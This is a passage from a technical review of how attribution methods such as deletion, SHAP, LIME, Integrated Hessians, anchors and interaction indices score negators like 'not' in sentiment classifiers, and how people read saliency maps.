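The diagnosis depends on trusting the deletion effect, but deletion is itself an attribution method, so checking another method against it may only measure how similar the two are. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that this happens in practice in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. On a BERT sentiment classifier, they compared deletion, input marginalization (which uses sampled replacements) and HEDGE, which scores a word or phrase after replacing the rest of the sentence with padding tokens. The standard test alters the words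 that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. As in the comparison by Pham and colleagues, deletion scored highest when the test deleted words (0.541, against 0.477 for input marginalization and 0.466 for HEDGE), and input marginalization scored highest when the test replaced them. HEDGE came last in both tests but scored highest in one that Ju and colleagues designed around padding.

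The objection applies to SHAP in particular. In a two-unit phrase, the negator's Shapley value is by definition the average of its effect on its own and its deletion effect, so a test based only on the deletion effect penalises SHAP for working as designed. Someone who wants to know how the negator contributes across many incomplete versions of the sentence has no reason to accept that test.

For a single negator, though, the deletion effect has two advantages. Removing "not" from "The film is not bad" leaves an ordinary sentence, so the result shows directly how the classifier behaves. The tests that Ju and colleagues criticise altered 20% of the words in a text, which often leaves something no person would write. The deletion effect also shows whether "not" counted for or against the verdict, which is what most readers want to know when they see the word coloured.

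Repetition can still make the deletion effect misleading. In "Not bad, not bad at all", deleting either "not" alone may barely change the score because the other remains, even though the model relies heavily on negation. Deleting both together would show that reliance.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, give a reason to be wary of running several attribution methods and trusting the sign on which most of them agree. Their study scored features from a sparse autoencoder rather than words. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the features of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, and used SHAP to score each feature's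 contribution. Then they changed the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how each change shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

Across 116 features, SHAP scores averaged over many sentences correlated weakly with the measured size of a feature's effect (0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network). Their correlations with the effect's direction were −0.054 and −0.157, neither distinguishable from zero. In the neural network, SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input agreed with one another fairly well, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but none predicted the direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence of faithfulness. The same probably holds for words, since methods that share a baseline or average in a similar way can also share an error.

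Part of the failure came from averaging over sentences. SHAP scores taken one sentence at a time, counting only the active features, correlated positively with direction, at 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the neural network. The averaged scores correlated negatively, at −0.311 and −0.438. Some features, such as "not", raise the score in some sentences and lower it in others, so they have no single direction. The average attribution for "not" over a whole test set is therefore a poor guide to its sign in any one sentence.

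Even so, 0.144 and 0.094 are weak correlations, and they do not estimate how often SHAP gets the sign of a word right. The scores explained the small classifiers, while the test measured GPT-2's own choice of words, so some of the mismatch may reflect a difference between the classifiers and GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know whether the features matter to the language model itself. A deletion test on a sentiment classifier avoids the problem by using the same model for the explanation and the check.

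They also edited sentences to change the sentiment in a known way. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. For negators, this is a reason to measure how the classifier's score changes when "not" is removed, rather than rely on an explanation of the shortened sentence to show the effect.

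### What the stability studies measured

The most relevant recent study of paraphrasing and explanations is *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, April 2026). They used SHAP to explain three sentiment classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. To make paraphrases, they gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced by a synonym from WordNet, a large dictionary database. Their measure, the Explanation Stability Score, is higher when explanations are more alike. For BERT on the SST-2 test sentences, it fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 after paraphrasing, a drop of 14% (p = 0.021). It also fell in the other 11 combinations of model and data.

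The Explanation Stability Score falls consistently, but it measures the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of different sentences with the same label, not between those of a sentence and its paraphrase. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. Sakib and colleagues compute the average for pairs of original sentences and for pairs of paraphrased sentences, then compare the two.

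There is little reason to expect different sentences to have similar lists of scores. "The acting is superb" and "I laughed from start to finish" are both positive, but comparing their lists position by position matches "acting" with "laughed" and "superb" with "start". This may be why the similarity scores are so low even before paraphrasing. A synonym that splits into more tokens than the original word would also shift every later score by at least one place, so the similarity could fall even if no word's attribution had changed much.

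The Explanation Stability Score can miss sign changes. If paraphrasing reversed the sign of every attribution in every sentence, the cosine similarities between sentences would stay the same, and so would the score. A fall in the score doesn't show that negators changed sign either, and Sakib and colleagues report nothing specific to negators.

Sampling noise is another problem. SHAP got 100 evaluations per text, while a 19-word sentence, about average for SST-2, has more than 500,000 versions with some words removed. Sakib and colleagues fixed the random seed, which makes the numbers reproducible but not precise. They acknowledge that SHAP's noise affects the score, but they don't report how much the score varies between runs, so a difference of 0.015 is hard to interpret. Their procedure also doesn't discard paraphrases that change the verdict. The study is reasonable evidence that swapping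 synonyms disturbs SHAP explanations somewhat, but it doesn't show how often negators change sign.

Two studies from 2022 compared each text with its own rewording, but used rewordings chosen to change the explanation as much as possible. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program that tries synonyms for each word in a text and keeps the one that changes the explanation most, provided that the predicted class stays the same. In one film review, it replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The correlation between the old and new word scores from integrated gradients was only 0.18, although the classifier's confidence hardly changed.

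The program doesn't replace stop words, which are very common words such as "the". Most stop-word lists include "not", so it would usually stay in place while the words around it changed, much as when "not poor" replaces "not bad". But the study reports correlations over all words, so it doesn't show how often "not" changed sign. Many of the substitutes would also fail a check by human judges. In the IMDB reviews, the most common replacement for "bad" was "wicked", which can be praise, and in another collection the most common replacement for "film" was "cinematographic".

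Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, addressed this weakness. Their program asks a language model for words that fit the context, and they measure the damage relative to the size of the edit:

k = change in the attributions / change in the text

A high k means that a small edit caused a large change in the explanation. For one classifier, replacing "press the delete key" with "hit the delete key" gave a correlation of −0.05 between the explanations and a k of 30. The older program's paraphrase, "newspaper the delete key", gave a correlation of 0.6 and a k of 1.1.

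Replacing "press" with "hit" is a fair paraphrase, but it lowered the classifier's probability for "negative" from 0.99 to 0.95. The drop is more noticeable in log-odds, from about 4.6 to 2.9. The two sentences still get the same class, but they would fail any strict test of whether their scores are similar.

Attacks like these show that a damaging paraphrase exists, but not how often one would occur in ordinary use. In the first of the two studies, randomly chosen synonyms changed the explanations less than the attack did. A security team that expects manipulated explanations needs to know the worst case, but someone deciding whether to trust the colour of "not" in normal reviews needs to know how often paraphrases are damaging when they weren't chosen for their effect on the explanation.

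### Must similar sentences get similar explanations?

Both teams base their attacks on a principle from earlier work on faithfulness, that if a model gives the same output for two similar inputs, its explanations should be similar too. When the explanations differ, they say, at least one can't be faithful. They give the example of a doctor who reads two nearly identical patient records with the same prediction but different explanations, and who wouldn't understand or trust either explanation.

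Ju and colleagues reply that the model may have processed the two inputs differently. If so, a method that gave the same explanation for both would be unfaithful. Predicting the same class for both inputs is weak evidence that the model processed them the same way, because with only two classes, a model that chose at random would do so half the time.

Ju and colleagues tested the reply with a model that shows which words it uses. One part selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and the other part classifies the sentence from those words alone. They then searched for synonym substitutions that changed the selection but not the predicted class. The test used no attribution method, so none could have caused the changes in selection. For 31.8% of SST-2 sentences, replacing up to 10% of the words could make the model select none of the same words, even when synonyms were counted as the same.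 With up to 20% replaced, the share was 50.5%.

This is strong evidence that a model can make the same prediction in different ways, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because the researchers, like the attackers, searched for the worst cases. A model that must discard 80% of the words may also be easier to disturb than an ordinary classifier, which can use all of them.

Patel's results also show that attributions can change a lot even when the predicted class stays the same. Depending on how Patel grouped the ages, only 0.8% to 5.8% of people got a different predicted class, but 45% to 94% kept the same class and had a large change in the SHAP attribution for age. The model received a different age in that experiment, and Patel shows mathematically that KernelSHAP correctly explained the model's response to it, so it would have been a mistake to call the method unstable.

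In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tested whether the model or the explanation method causes unstable explanations. They added random noise to the word embeddings, which pass through the model, and separately to the model's output probabilities, which affect only the explanation method. As they increased the noise in the embeddings, the rankings of words became less similar. Noise in the output probabilities left the rankings unchanged. The results were the same for LIME and two versions of SHAP, and for three kinds of classifier. They conclude that the model is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

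The experiment supports this conclusion less well than it seems to, though the conclusion may still be right. Even the largest output noise changed nothing, which is odd because its variance was 1 and probabilities only run from 0 to 1. The formula adds one noise term to each class and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If every altered copy of a text gets the same noise terms, LIME's coefficients are all multiplied by the same number, so the ranking of their sizes can't change, however unstable LIME might be in other ways. The test also can't detect a method that is consistently wrong. SHAP, for example, would pass because it would give "by no means" −0.25 every time.

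Ju and colleagues have the stronger argument on the general principle. If a model is sensitive to wording, a faithful explanation of it must vary with the wording, so instability alone doesn't show that the explanation method is at fault. The attackers still have a legitimate complaint on behalf of the doctor, who has to use the model and its explanation together. A high sign-change rate is a problem for the doctor whether the instability comes from the model or the explanation.

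The reply doesn't refute a narrower version of the principle. If the classifier gives two paraphrases nearly the same score, and removing the negator moves both scores in the same direction, then an explanation meant to show the effect of removing the negator should have the same sign for both. This version allows the model to process the sentences differently in every other respect. In the invented case, the 18 pairs violate it and the 12 don't.

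Ju and colleagues suggest two ways to make the broader comparison fairer, and both suit negators. One is to train the classifier to resist misleading substitutions before using it to test explanations. The other is to exclude low-confidence predictions, because the model's reasoning is more likely to be erratic in those cases. The second is easy to apply, but it may remove many "not bad" sentences, which tend to score near the middle.

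### When the model is retrained

Everything so far assumes one fixed classifier. But companies retrain their models regularly, and retraining can change a negator's attribution even when the sentence and the explanation method stay the same. When two features carry overlapping information, equally good models can rely on either of them. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of the features can then reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and also put every pair of features in order.

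In these experiments, retraining changed the order of feature importance much more than sampling noise did. The order was unstable for 87% of feature pairs across 20 neural networks trained on the tumour data from different random starting points, compared with 11% across reruns of KernelSHAP on one network.

Caraker and colleagues also looked at "not bad". They fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews five times with different random seeds and ranked the words of test sentences by how much attention they received. The rankings were nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.956, and only 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable. "Not" and "bad" were one of the unstable pairs, and their order flipped in 40% of comparisons. The rate was also 40% when they added small random changes to the attention weights of ten copies of the model instead of retraining it.

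The "not bad" result is suggestive at best. With five models, a 40% rate means that one or two ranked the pair differently from the rest. Attention scores are never negative, so they can reveal a change in which word ranked higher but not a change of sign. The theorem doesn't clearly apply, because "not" and "bad" often occur together but aren't interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues call the language-model results preliminary.

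A sign-change rate describes one set of trained weights, so it is worth measuring again after each retraining. Training the same classifier with five different seeds and repeating the count would show whether the 20% in the invented case is typical of that kind of model or specific to one training run. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over 25 or more retrained models, which gives much more stable rankings. The average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but it can't replace an explanation of a particular prediction, because the classifier that made the prediction is only one of the models averaged and may use "not" differently from the others.

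## Scoring the negator together with the word it reverses

A single score for "not" in "not bad" has to represent both its own effect and its deletion effect, which often have opposite signs. A separate score for the interaction between the two words avoids this problem. For a negator n and an adjective a,

interaction of n and a = v(n, a) − v(n) − v(a) + v(∅)

The interaction is the difference between the phrase's actual score and the score that the two words would produce by addition. In the running example, v(∅) = 0, v(not) = −1, v(bad) = −2 and v(not, bad) = +1. Addition would give the phrase −3, but the model gives it +1, so the interaction is 1 − (−3) = +4.

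The interaction also equals the negator's deletion effect minus its own effect, here 3 − (−1) = 4. In a two-unit phrase, deletion, Shapley values and LIME differ only in how much of the interaction they add to the negator's own effect. Deletion adds all of it, the Shapley value adds half, and LIME adds the share λ.

| Phrase | Own effect of negator | Own effect of adjective | Interaction | Score of phrase | Shapley value of negator |
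|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | −1 | −2 | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| "by no means poor" | −2.5 | −1 | +4.5 | +1 | −0.25 |
| "not good" | −1 | +2 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2.25 |
| "not bad", adding model | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

The first two negators have Shapley values with opposite signs, but their interactions are both positive and nearly equal. "By no means" has a lower own effect, −2.5, and half of its +4.5 interaction isn't enough to outweigh it. Showing both numbers lets a reader see why its Shapley value is slightly negative.

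Scoring the two words separately can also hide a serious difference between models. Suppose "not" counts as praise in one model and "bad" has no effect, so that v(not) = +1, v(bad) = 0 and v(not, bad) = +1. The Shapley values for "not bad" are then +1 and 0, the same as in the model that reverses "bad", but the interaction is 0 instead of +4.

However, a positive interaction doesn't prove that the negator reverses anything. Janizek and colleagues found that several negative adjectives describing the same film interacted positively, because each additional one mattered less. The same could happen with "not" and "bad". Suppose "not" lowers the score by 1 on its own and "bad" lowers it by 2, but together they lower it by only 2.5. Their interaction is +0.5, yet deleting "not" still raises the score. "Not" would raise the score of "bad" only if the interaction were greater than +1, outweighing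 the negator's own effect of −1. An explanation should therefore report each word's own effect alongside the interaction.

The measured interaction also depends on the scale. The adding model has no interaction in log-odds, but converting its four scores to probabilities gives 0.50, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, which produces an apparent interaction of +0.16.

### Finding the interaction inside a network

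The formula needs the model's scores for incomplete phrases such as "This movie is not". Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, avoided these inputs by following a phrase through an LSTM as it reads the whole sentence. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits the network's internal state after each word into two parts:

state = β + γ

β contains what the chosen phrase contributes by itself, and γ contains everything that involves at least one word outside the phrase. Both start at zero. At each word, the LSTM adds up several contributions, passes the sum through a curved function such as tanh, and multiplies some of the results together. The curve makes it unclear how much of the output belongs to each contribution, so the method averages over every order in which they could be added, as a Shapley value does. With two contributions, the share of the first is

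½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

The method then multiplies out the products. Terms that come only from the phrase go into β, and terms that mix the phrase with other words go into γ. After the last word, the classifier's final weights convert β into a score for the phrase.

To measure negation, Murdoch and colleagues took the score of a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" and subtracted the scores of the negator and of the phrase it negates. The remainder is the interaction between the two. They collected negated phrases of fewer than ten words from film reviews and grouped them by whether people had labelled the whole phrase positive or negative. The two groups' interactions were clearly separate and were among the most extreme interactions found in short phrases. When the scores came from deletion instead, the two groups overlapped around zero.

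The clearer separation doesn't prove that contextual decomposition is more faithful. Murdoch and colleagues interpret the overlap as negations that deletion missed, but the human labels record only what the phrases mean. If the network failed to reverse some of them, a faithful method would give those phrases an interaction near zero.

The part β can also be used to compare phrases. The nearest neighbours of the "not bad" interaction included "never dull", "n't drag" and "never fails", so this LSTM seems to have learned something general about negating negative words.

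Contextual decomposition depends on how LSTMs work, and Janizek and colleagues considered it hard to extend to networks with self-attention. Their own method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives the attribution of word i, and the second measures how much word j contributed to that attribution. For two different inputs,

Γ(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

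Here α and β are positions on the path from the baseline x′ to the input x, and this β is unrelated to the β of contextual decomposition. The second derivative measures how quickly the effect of one word changes as the other changes. Many networks use ReLU, which is made of two straight lines and so has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at the bend. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation when they compute the explanation, which doesn't require retraining.

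Two models disagreed on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer, predicted "positive" with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch predicted "negative" with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" by itself was negative. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". Its prediction is enough to show that it misread the sentence, and the interactions suggest this was probably because it failed to combine "not" with "bad" correctly. This is only one sentence, so a set of minimal pairs would be a better basis for a general claim about either model.

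Integrated Hessians can mis-score a negator because it puts part of the interaction into the scores for the individual words. In the earlier toy model f(n, a) = a(1 − 2n) − 0.5n, with n = 1 for "not" and a = −1 for "bad", the pair formula gives an interaction of 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = +2. The second derivative is −2, so Integrated Hessians gives 1 × (−1) × (−2) × ¼ = +0.5 in each direction, or +1 in total. The other +1 is split between the individual scores, so "not" gets 0 instead of its own effect of −0.5, and "bad" gets −0.5 instead of −1. A reader would wrongly conclude that "not" does nothing by itself in this model.

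Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, describe this problem as leakage. They show it in a small transformer that adds integers, where Integrated Hessians gives a minus sign a score of its own, although a minus sign has no value until a number follows it. Their remedy keeps one word in place and measures how its attribution changes when the other words appear. For a negator and an adjective,

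effect of a on the attribution of n = (attribution of n with a present) − (attribution of n with a absent)

In "not bad", the Shapley value of "not" is +1 with "bad" present and −1 without it, so "bad" contributes +2 to the attribution of "not". In "by no means poor", the negator's −0.25 splits into an own effect of −2.5 and a contribution of +2.25 from "poor". Splitting the score this way is probably the most direct explanation of a sign change, because it starts from the score that puzzled the reader. In longer texts, the method averages the change over different combinations of the other words.

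The approach works with any attribution method that can handle masked inputs. Baniecki and colleagues applied it to the language model Gemma 3, using prompts in which people had marked two to four interacting pairs of tokens, including negations. They describe this as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say that a rigorous comparison would also need to measure faithfulness. These examples therefore show that the method runs on a language model, but not how reliably it finds negation.

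### Treating the phrase as a unit

Some readers may care less about how "not" and "bad" interact than about what "not bad" contributes as a phrase. Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley Values*, answer this second question. They let words join the text in groups of up to k words as well as one at a time. A group T then receives

joint value of T = Σ q(|S|) × [ v(S ∪ T) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words outside T, and q(|S|) is the probability that exactly the words in S have joined before T arrives as a group. With two words and k = 2, the first arrival is equally likely to be "not", "bad" or both together, so every q is one third. "Not" gets ⅓(−1) + ⅓(3) = +0.67, "bad" gets 0, and the pair gets ⅓(1) = +0.33. In "by no means poor", the negator gets −0.17, the adjective +0.83 and the pair +0.33. The paraphrase still changes the sign of the negator's score but leaves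 the pair's score unchanged.

A positive joint value shows that the phrase raises the score, but not that the negator reversed the other word. Harris and colleagues illustrate negation with a review that says "won't be disappointed". In their network, "disappointed" alone had a value of −0.00002, "won't" alone had +0.00006, and the two together had a positive value. A model that simply added the two words' values would also give the pair a positive value, so the example doesn't show that the network had learned negation. The network also received only a list of the words present, without their order.

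Harris and colleagues suggest starting with ordinary Shapley values, then setting k to 2, and looking at larger groups only if a question remains. For a negator, it is also worth computing the interaction when k is 2, to see whether the effect of the phrase differs from the sum of its words' effects.

Anchors, the rules that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed after their LIME example, also treat the phrase as a unit, but in a different way. An anchor is a set of words that, when kept, nearly always preserves the prediction even if other words in the sentence change. Its precision is the share of altered copies containing the anchor that keep the original prediction, usually required to be at least 0.95. Its coverage is the probability that a random altered copy contains the anchor.

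The search for {"not", "bad"} starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. Suppose it is explaining the running example model's positive prediction for "This movie is not bad", and each word outside the rule has a 50% chance of being absent. The rule {"not"} has a precision of 50%, because the prediction is positive only when "bad" is also present. {"bad"} also has a precision of 50%, and {"movie"} has a lower one. Adding "bad" to {"not"}, or "not" to {"bad"}, raises the precision to 100%, so the search stops at {"not", "bad"}.

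The algorithm can't test every copy, so it estimates each candidate's precision and uses most of its samples on the ones that are hardest to rank. It keeps the ten best rules at each step, because a word that looks weak alone may be useful in a pair. Among the rules that pass, it chooses the one with the highest coverage.

An anchor gives "not" no sign that a paraphrase could change, but its guarantee covers only copies made from one sentence. In the version by Ribeiro and colleagues, random words of the same part of speech replace the missing ones and the copies keep the original length, so "not" always comes directly before "bad". The rule as written also applies to "This movie is bad, not good", which contains both words but should get the opposite prediction.

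Lopardo and Garreau also used a rule-based classifier that accepts a review containing either "good" or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, the anchor was just {"good"}, the shorter of the two sufficient rules. An anchor can therefore leave out a negation that the model uses.

The other problem is that repeating a word can remove it from the anchor. For a classifier that needed both "very" and "good", the anchor included "very" when it occurred four times but not five, because the algorithm masks each occurrence separately with a probability of one half. With "good" fixed, at least one of four copies of "very" stays unmasked 93.75% of the time, just below the threshold. With five copies, the figure is 96.9%, which exceeds it. Similarly, a review that repeats "not" five times could lose the word from its anchor.

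Rules can also be too narrow to be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on tables of personal and financial data, and a single anchor applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of new cases on average, depending on the data and model. Predictions near the boundary between two classes tend to need long rules that apply to even fewer cases, and "not bad" often falls near that boundary.

### Longer texts and language models

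A text of d words has d(d − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for a sentence of 20 words and 499,500 for a text of 1,000. Scoring every pair quickly becomes impractical as texts get longer. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by searching for the few interactions that matter, including those among more than two words.

SPEX writes the model's score as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of words. A term changes sign each time one of its words is masked. In "not bad", the term for the pair is a quarter of the interaction, or +1. Most terms are close to zero in practice, so SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair garbled messages, and works out from the scores which terms are large. With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, their formula gives about 38,000 runs of the model for a text of 1,000 words, which is far fewer than one run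 per pair but still too many when someone needs an explanation immediately.

The SPEX paper opens with the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails". SPEX identified an interaction between the two words, which shows that "fails" is favourable here only because "never" comes before it. The sentiment model was a fine-tuned DistilBERT, and the larger language models in the study answered questions instead of classifying sentiment.

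On long texts, SPEX was about 20% better than single-word methods at predicting the model's output when random words were masked. Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail when many small interactions matter instead of a few large ones. Two later papers, *ProxySPEX* (2025) and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), propose ways to estimate interactions with less computation.

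### Two negators and one adjective

A pair score assumes that one word reverses one other word. "It is not true that the film is not bad" has two negators, and the outer one reverses the whole phrase "not bad". A simple model of this sentence is

f = −a(1 − 2n₁)(1 − 2n₂)

Each variable is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent, with a for "bad" and n₁ and n₂ for the negators. "Bad" alone scores −1, either negator raises this to +1, and both together bring it back to −1. Multiplying out the brackets gives

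f = −a + 2an₁ + 2an₂ − 4an₁n₂

In "not bad", the single negator has a Shapley value of +1. With both negators, each has a Shapley value of 2/2 − 4/3 = −1/3, and so does "bad". A saliency map would show three equally negative words. The map would look the same for a model that gave each word a fixed score of −1/3 and did not account for negation.

Adding pair scores doesn't solve the problem. The words' own effects and the pair interactions predict −1 + 2 + 2 = +3, but the model gives −1. The missing −4 is a three-way interaction, which exists only when all three words are present. Methods that stop at pairs have to leave it out or spread it over the pairs, and they do so differently:

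| Pair score | Either negator with "bad" | The two negators |
|---|---|---|
| Third word absent | +2 | 0 |
| Third word present | −2 | −4 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0 | −2 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, pairs only | +2/3 | −4/3 |

The Shapley interaction index averages the first two rows with equal weights, so it is zero for "not" and "bad", although each negator reverses the adjective in both cases. The Shapley–Taylor index gives the first row twice the weight of the second and has a small positive value.

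Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues proved a related result in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (June 2026). Their model has three yes-or-no inputs and returns 1 if an odd number are "yes", a rule known as parity. Double negation works similarly, since the sentiment depends on whether the number of reversals is odd or even. They replace each missing input with a fair coin toss, so the average output is ½ unless all three inputs are known. No single input or pair has an effect alone, and the whole signal is a three-way interaction of +½ or −½. Some indices give every pair a score of zero, while the Shapley interaction index gives every pair +¼ or −¼, which looks like an effect of two inputs.

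They list the Shapley–Taylor index among those that return zero. This is true if the calculation also scores triples. If it stops at pairs, the formula divides the three-way interaction among the pairs and gives each one +1/6 or −1/6.

The theorem assumes this uniform background, not deletion. For the film sentence, that would mean filling the adjective's place with "good" or "bad" at random, and including or omitting each missing negator at random. Every pair score would then be zero before any averaging. With deletion, "bad" alone scores −1 and "not bad" scores +1, so the pair has an interaction of +2. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that pair scores are zero for double negation under deletion, although the table shows that they can still mislead. Aghilar and colleagues describe their result as an exact failure on one kind of model, not a universal result.

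One proposal is to describe each input by how much it improves the prediction in the least helpful context, alone, and in the most helpful context. In the parity model, an input adds nothing alone but improves the prediction by ½ once the other two are known. This correctly identifies a joint effect, but it measures how much an input reduces the error, not whether "not" pushed the sentiment up or down.

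When the scopes are clear, a simpler solution is to group words by grammatical scope. If "not bad" counts as one unit, it scores +1, the outer negator scores 0, and the whole sentence scores −1. The interaction between the outer negator and the unit is −1 − 0 − 1 = −2, which correctly shows a reversal. The explanation then has two steps. First "not" reverses "bad", and then the outer negator reverses "not bad".

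### Choosing what to compute

The pair formula needs four runs of the classifier to score one negator with one adjective. Searching a whole text takes much more computation. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampling method for Shapley interactions would need about 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, even for a small network. Integrated Hessians was faster for inputs of that size.

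Readers also have limited time. Few will study 190 pair scores for a 20-word sentence, and both Baniecki and colleagues and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that interactions require effort. Showing only the pairs that contain the negator reduces the number to 19. Limiting these further to words in the negator's scope is risky, because a model may apply the negator to the wrong word, as BERT seemed to do with "good not gonna lie".

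Interactions are less sensitive to some fillers than single scores are. The filler that changed the sign of "by no means" earlier lowers the score by 0.5 for each missing unit. It leaves the interaction at +4.5 because it lowers v(n) and v(a) by 0.5 each and v(∅) by 1, and these changes cancel. If the model instead lowers the score by 0.5 for any incomplete text, however many units are missing, the changes don't cancel and the interaction rises to +5.

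The adjective's opposite can be the filler when ordinary English matters more than a neutral baseline. The four inputs are "The film is good", "The film is not good", "The film is bad" and "The film is not bad". With scores of +2, −1.5, −2 and +1, the interaction is 1 − (−1.5) − (−2) + 2 = +6.5. This is larger than +4 because it compares "bad" with "good" instead of with a missing word. The interaction equals the deletion effect of "not" before "bad" minus its deletion effect before "good", so anyone who has already tested the model with minimal pairs can calculate it without running the model again. For a model that only adds word scores, the interaction would be 0.

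## Reading and reporting a saliency map that contains a negator

Most people who read an explanation of a sentiment model will see only a sentence in which "not" has a colour, without interaction scores or minimal pairs. A strong colour shows that the word mattered to the score under the chosen method, but not that the model reversed anything. In the running example, "not" in "not good" has a Shapley value of −2.25 for the model that reverses adjectives and −2.5 for a model that just subtracts 2.5 for every "not". The word would look the same on both maps. Only "good" would differ (+0.75 for the first model and +2 for the second), and few readers would know how to interpret that difference.

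The colour is also a poor guide to other sentences. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measured how often such generalisations hold, using SHAP explanations of a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews and rules of the form "words of this kind get scores in this range". In one review, "memorable" scored 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. Only 3.1% of words more strongly positive than "memorable" scored at least that high.

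One of Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah's rules concerns the negators "not", "n't", "no" and "nothing", which nearly always had negative scores, whatever the sentiment of the sentence or of the word they modified. A range from −1 to 0.002 covered 89.5% of the negators. To reach their target of 90%, the researchers would have had to extend the range to 0.1, but it would then have covered 89% of words in general and barely distinguished negators from other words.

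A negative score for "not" on a map of this model is therefore weak evidence about the sentence, because about nine in ten negators get one. The model may still do more than add up word scores. Another RoBERTa classifier got all of Lu and Datta's simple "not bad" sentences right, and SHAP can give a negator a negative score even when removing it would lower the model's score. Deleting the negator and measuring how the model's score changes would show which explanation is correct.

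Seeing more examples helps a reader predict a word's score, but the improvement is slow. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah simulated a reader who expects every word to stay within 0.03 of the scores it has had so far. After one randomly chosen sentence, the reader's expectations held for 41% of the words that came up again. After 30 sentences, they held for 78%, partly because the expected ranges had become wider.

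### How people misread coloured words

Even a faithful map can mislead if people don't read the colours as intended. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers the same 150 review sentences with randomly chosen colour intensities. The participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Their 7,500 ratings depended on more than the colours. People gave lower ratings to short words and higher ones to words with strong sentiment.

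Both tendencies probably make readers underrate "not", which has three letters and usually appears near a longer, more emotional word. Readers may think "horrible" matters more than "not" even when both have the same colour. They may also rate "by no means" as more important than "not" because it is longer. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, so they are a sensible alternative when the explanation is mainly about the negator.

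A neighbouring word's colour also affects how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar experiment with 100 participants, sentences from Wikipedia and a model that supposedly checked facts. With random colours, a strongly coloured word made the next word seem more important if the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York", and less important if they were unrelated. With real SHAP values, the word on the right influenced ratings within phrases, and the direction of the effect depended on how strongly the rated word itself was coloured.

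The colour of "not" could change how readers interpret the colour of "bad", and vice versa, but it is hard to predict how. Jacovi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect exists in one common setting, and they question whether explanations should score single words at all. Neither experiment had people judge whether a word pushed the prediction up or down, so neither measures how often readers mistake the sign.

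### Do explanations help people predict a model?

A stricter test is whether people predict the model's output better after seeing an explanation. In the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, students predicted ten outputs without an explanation, ten more after seeing one, and another ten after seeing a second. They applied LIME explanations too broadly and were more careful with anchors. Still, one LIME explanation raised correct predictions for the income model from 54.8% to 68.3%. Students took 13 seconds per prediction with one anchor and 28.5 with one LIME explanation. After two explanations, they were no longer more accurate with anchors, getting 87.4% right compared with 89.9% for LIME.

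These percentages leave out cases where a student answered "I don't know". Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that this favours explanations that apply to very few cases. They made participants answer every question. They also chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so nobody could do well by giving the true answer instead of the model's.

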